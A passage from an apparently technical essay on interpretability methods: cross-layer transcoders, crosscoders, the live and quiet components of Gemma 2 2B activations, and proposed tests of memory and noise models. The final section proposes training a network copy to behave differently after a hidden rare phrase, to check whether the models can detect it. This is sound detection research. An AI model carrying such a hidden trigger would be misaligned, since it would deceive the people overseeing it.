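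*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a small Boolean network whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of shorter ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour. A connection from an early feature to a late layer is therefore not enough to establish memory.

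The extra connections have had mixed results. They raised the replacement score in the 18-layer model, although shorter paths seem to explain most of that gain. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two kinds of transcoder performed similarly on an image model. The cross-layer version matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary one when they replaced only the position that summarises the image. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer at every position. If the ordinary transcoders failed mainly because they lacked a linear memory of earlier features, the cross-layer version should have helped more.

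*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares both kinds of transcoder with a method that splits a network's weights into components. The weight-based method traded off accuracy and sparsity better than either transcoder under three measures of sparsity. The training objective may explain part of this advantage, because the weight-based method was trained to match the network's final predictions, while the transcoders in that comparison were trained to match individual layers.

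*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note, introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on several layers. In its basic form, one set of features reads from all the layers and reconstructs all of them. Later activations can therefore affect how earlier ones are reconstructed. Memory can use only the past, so a crosscoder's connections could count as memory only if its encoder were restricted to earlier layers.

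Standard crosscoders may also combine less information across layers than they are designed to. *fmxcoders* finds that the typical feature writes to many layers with similar strength, but that only one or two layers effectively determine when it is active. The outgoing weights alone would therefore exaggerate how many layers contribute to each feature.

### Setting aside a quiet component

Another approach separates the directions that strongly affect a network's output from those that do not. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) did this for Gemma 2 2B by measuring how small changes at one layer affect the final layer and averaging the responses over 1,000 prompts. They call the 1,536 directions with the largest average effect "live" and the remaining 768 "quiet".

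The live component is a linear projection of the activation, since projecting it again changes nothing. Noroozi and colleagues trained a dictionary on this component and measured how much of the model's loss each replacement recovered, relative to a baseline that replaced the activation with zeros.

| What replaces the activation | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact live component, without the quiet one | 95% | 92% |
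| Dictionary's reconstruction of the live component | 93–94% | 89–90% |
| That reconstruction plus the exact quiet component | 99% | 99% |

Most of the damage in the second row comes from dropping the quiet component, not from errors in the dictionary, so that component is not negligible. In the earlier illustration, where the normal loss was 3 and the loss with zeros was 12, recovering only 95% of the difference would raise the loss by 0.45 and perplexity by 57%.

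Noroozi and colleagues suggest that discarding the quiet component may remove noise. In one set of tests, simple classifiers restricted to a few coordinates did better with the live component than with the full activation. But "quiet" means having a weak average effect on the output, whereas noise in the Mori–Zwanzig sense is what cannot be predicted from the resolved variables. A component might have either property without the other. For example, a quiet component might be perfectly predictable from the live features.

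An average can also hide strong effects. If a direction raises an output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that a quiet direction may matter in specific contexts or at intermediate layers. They average over prompts of at most 64 tokens, so they could easily miss a direction that matters only after a rare phrase.

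One way to test whether the quiet component behaves like noise would be to replace it with the quiet component from another text with similar live features. Restoring the exact component doesn't test this, because it inserts the recorded value, as an error node does. If the model's predictions kept the right distribution after the swap, a noise model might be adequate. If they got worse, the particular value would matter, and the next step would be to check whether earlier features predict it.

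### An experiment that would decide the matter

Gemma 2 2B would be a practical model for a full test because Gemma Scope provides dictionaries for it. The experiment would use a flexible regression to predict each layer's features from those of the layer before, including features at other positions in the text. It would then add features from earlier layers, one layer at a time, and measure the improvement on new text. A control could swap the earlier features between texts with similar present features. Any improvement due to real memory should disappear after the swap, while improvement due to the regression's extra flexibility should remain.

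The next step would be to run several reduced models from the first layer to the output:

- one with only the Markovian term;
- one with the Markovian and memory terms;
- one with both terms and noise drawn at random from a fitted distribution;
- one with recorded error nodes, for comparison.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* distinguishes two ways to test a reduced model. The first gives each layer the original network's activations, which tests each layer's prediction separately. The second gives each layer activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements, which tests whether the reduced model can run by itself. The comparison should use the network's predictions as well as the reconstruction error, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that better reconstruction does not always give better predictions.

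The researchers would then change individual features in the original network and in each reduced model. A memory model should predict how the later leftover responds, as it did when x started at 2 in the three-layer example. If it predicts ordinary runs well but mispredicts the response to these changes, its kernel probably reflects correlations between features instead of their effects on one another.

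To test the noise model, the researchers could train a copy of the network to behave differently after a rare phrase, and leave that phrase out of the data used to fit the noise model. They would then check whether the noise model's range of outputs includes the hidden behaviour. They would also test it on ordinary text about unfamiliar subjects to measure how often it raises false alarms.

If adding earlier features to a regression on the present ones doesn't improve it, there is no evidence of memory in the errors, and what remains is noise relative to the present features. If one or two earlier layers provide most of the improvement and the model predicts the effects of interventions on new text, a short memory is a useful description. If the kernel needs nearly every earlier layer and as many parameters as the original network, the description may be accurate but explains little. If the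 model fails on the hidden phrase, it would still be useful for ordinary text but unsuitable for ruling out rare behaviour.
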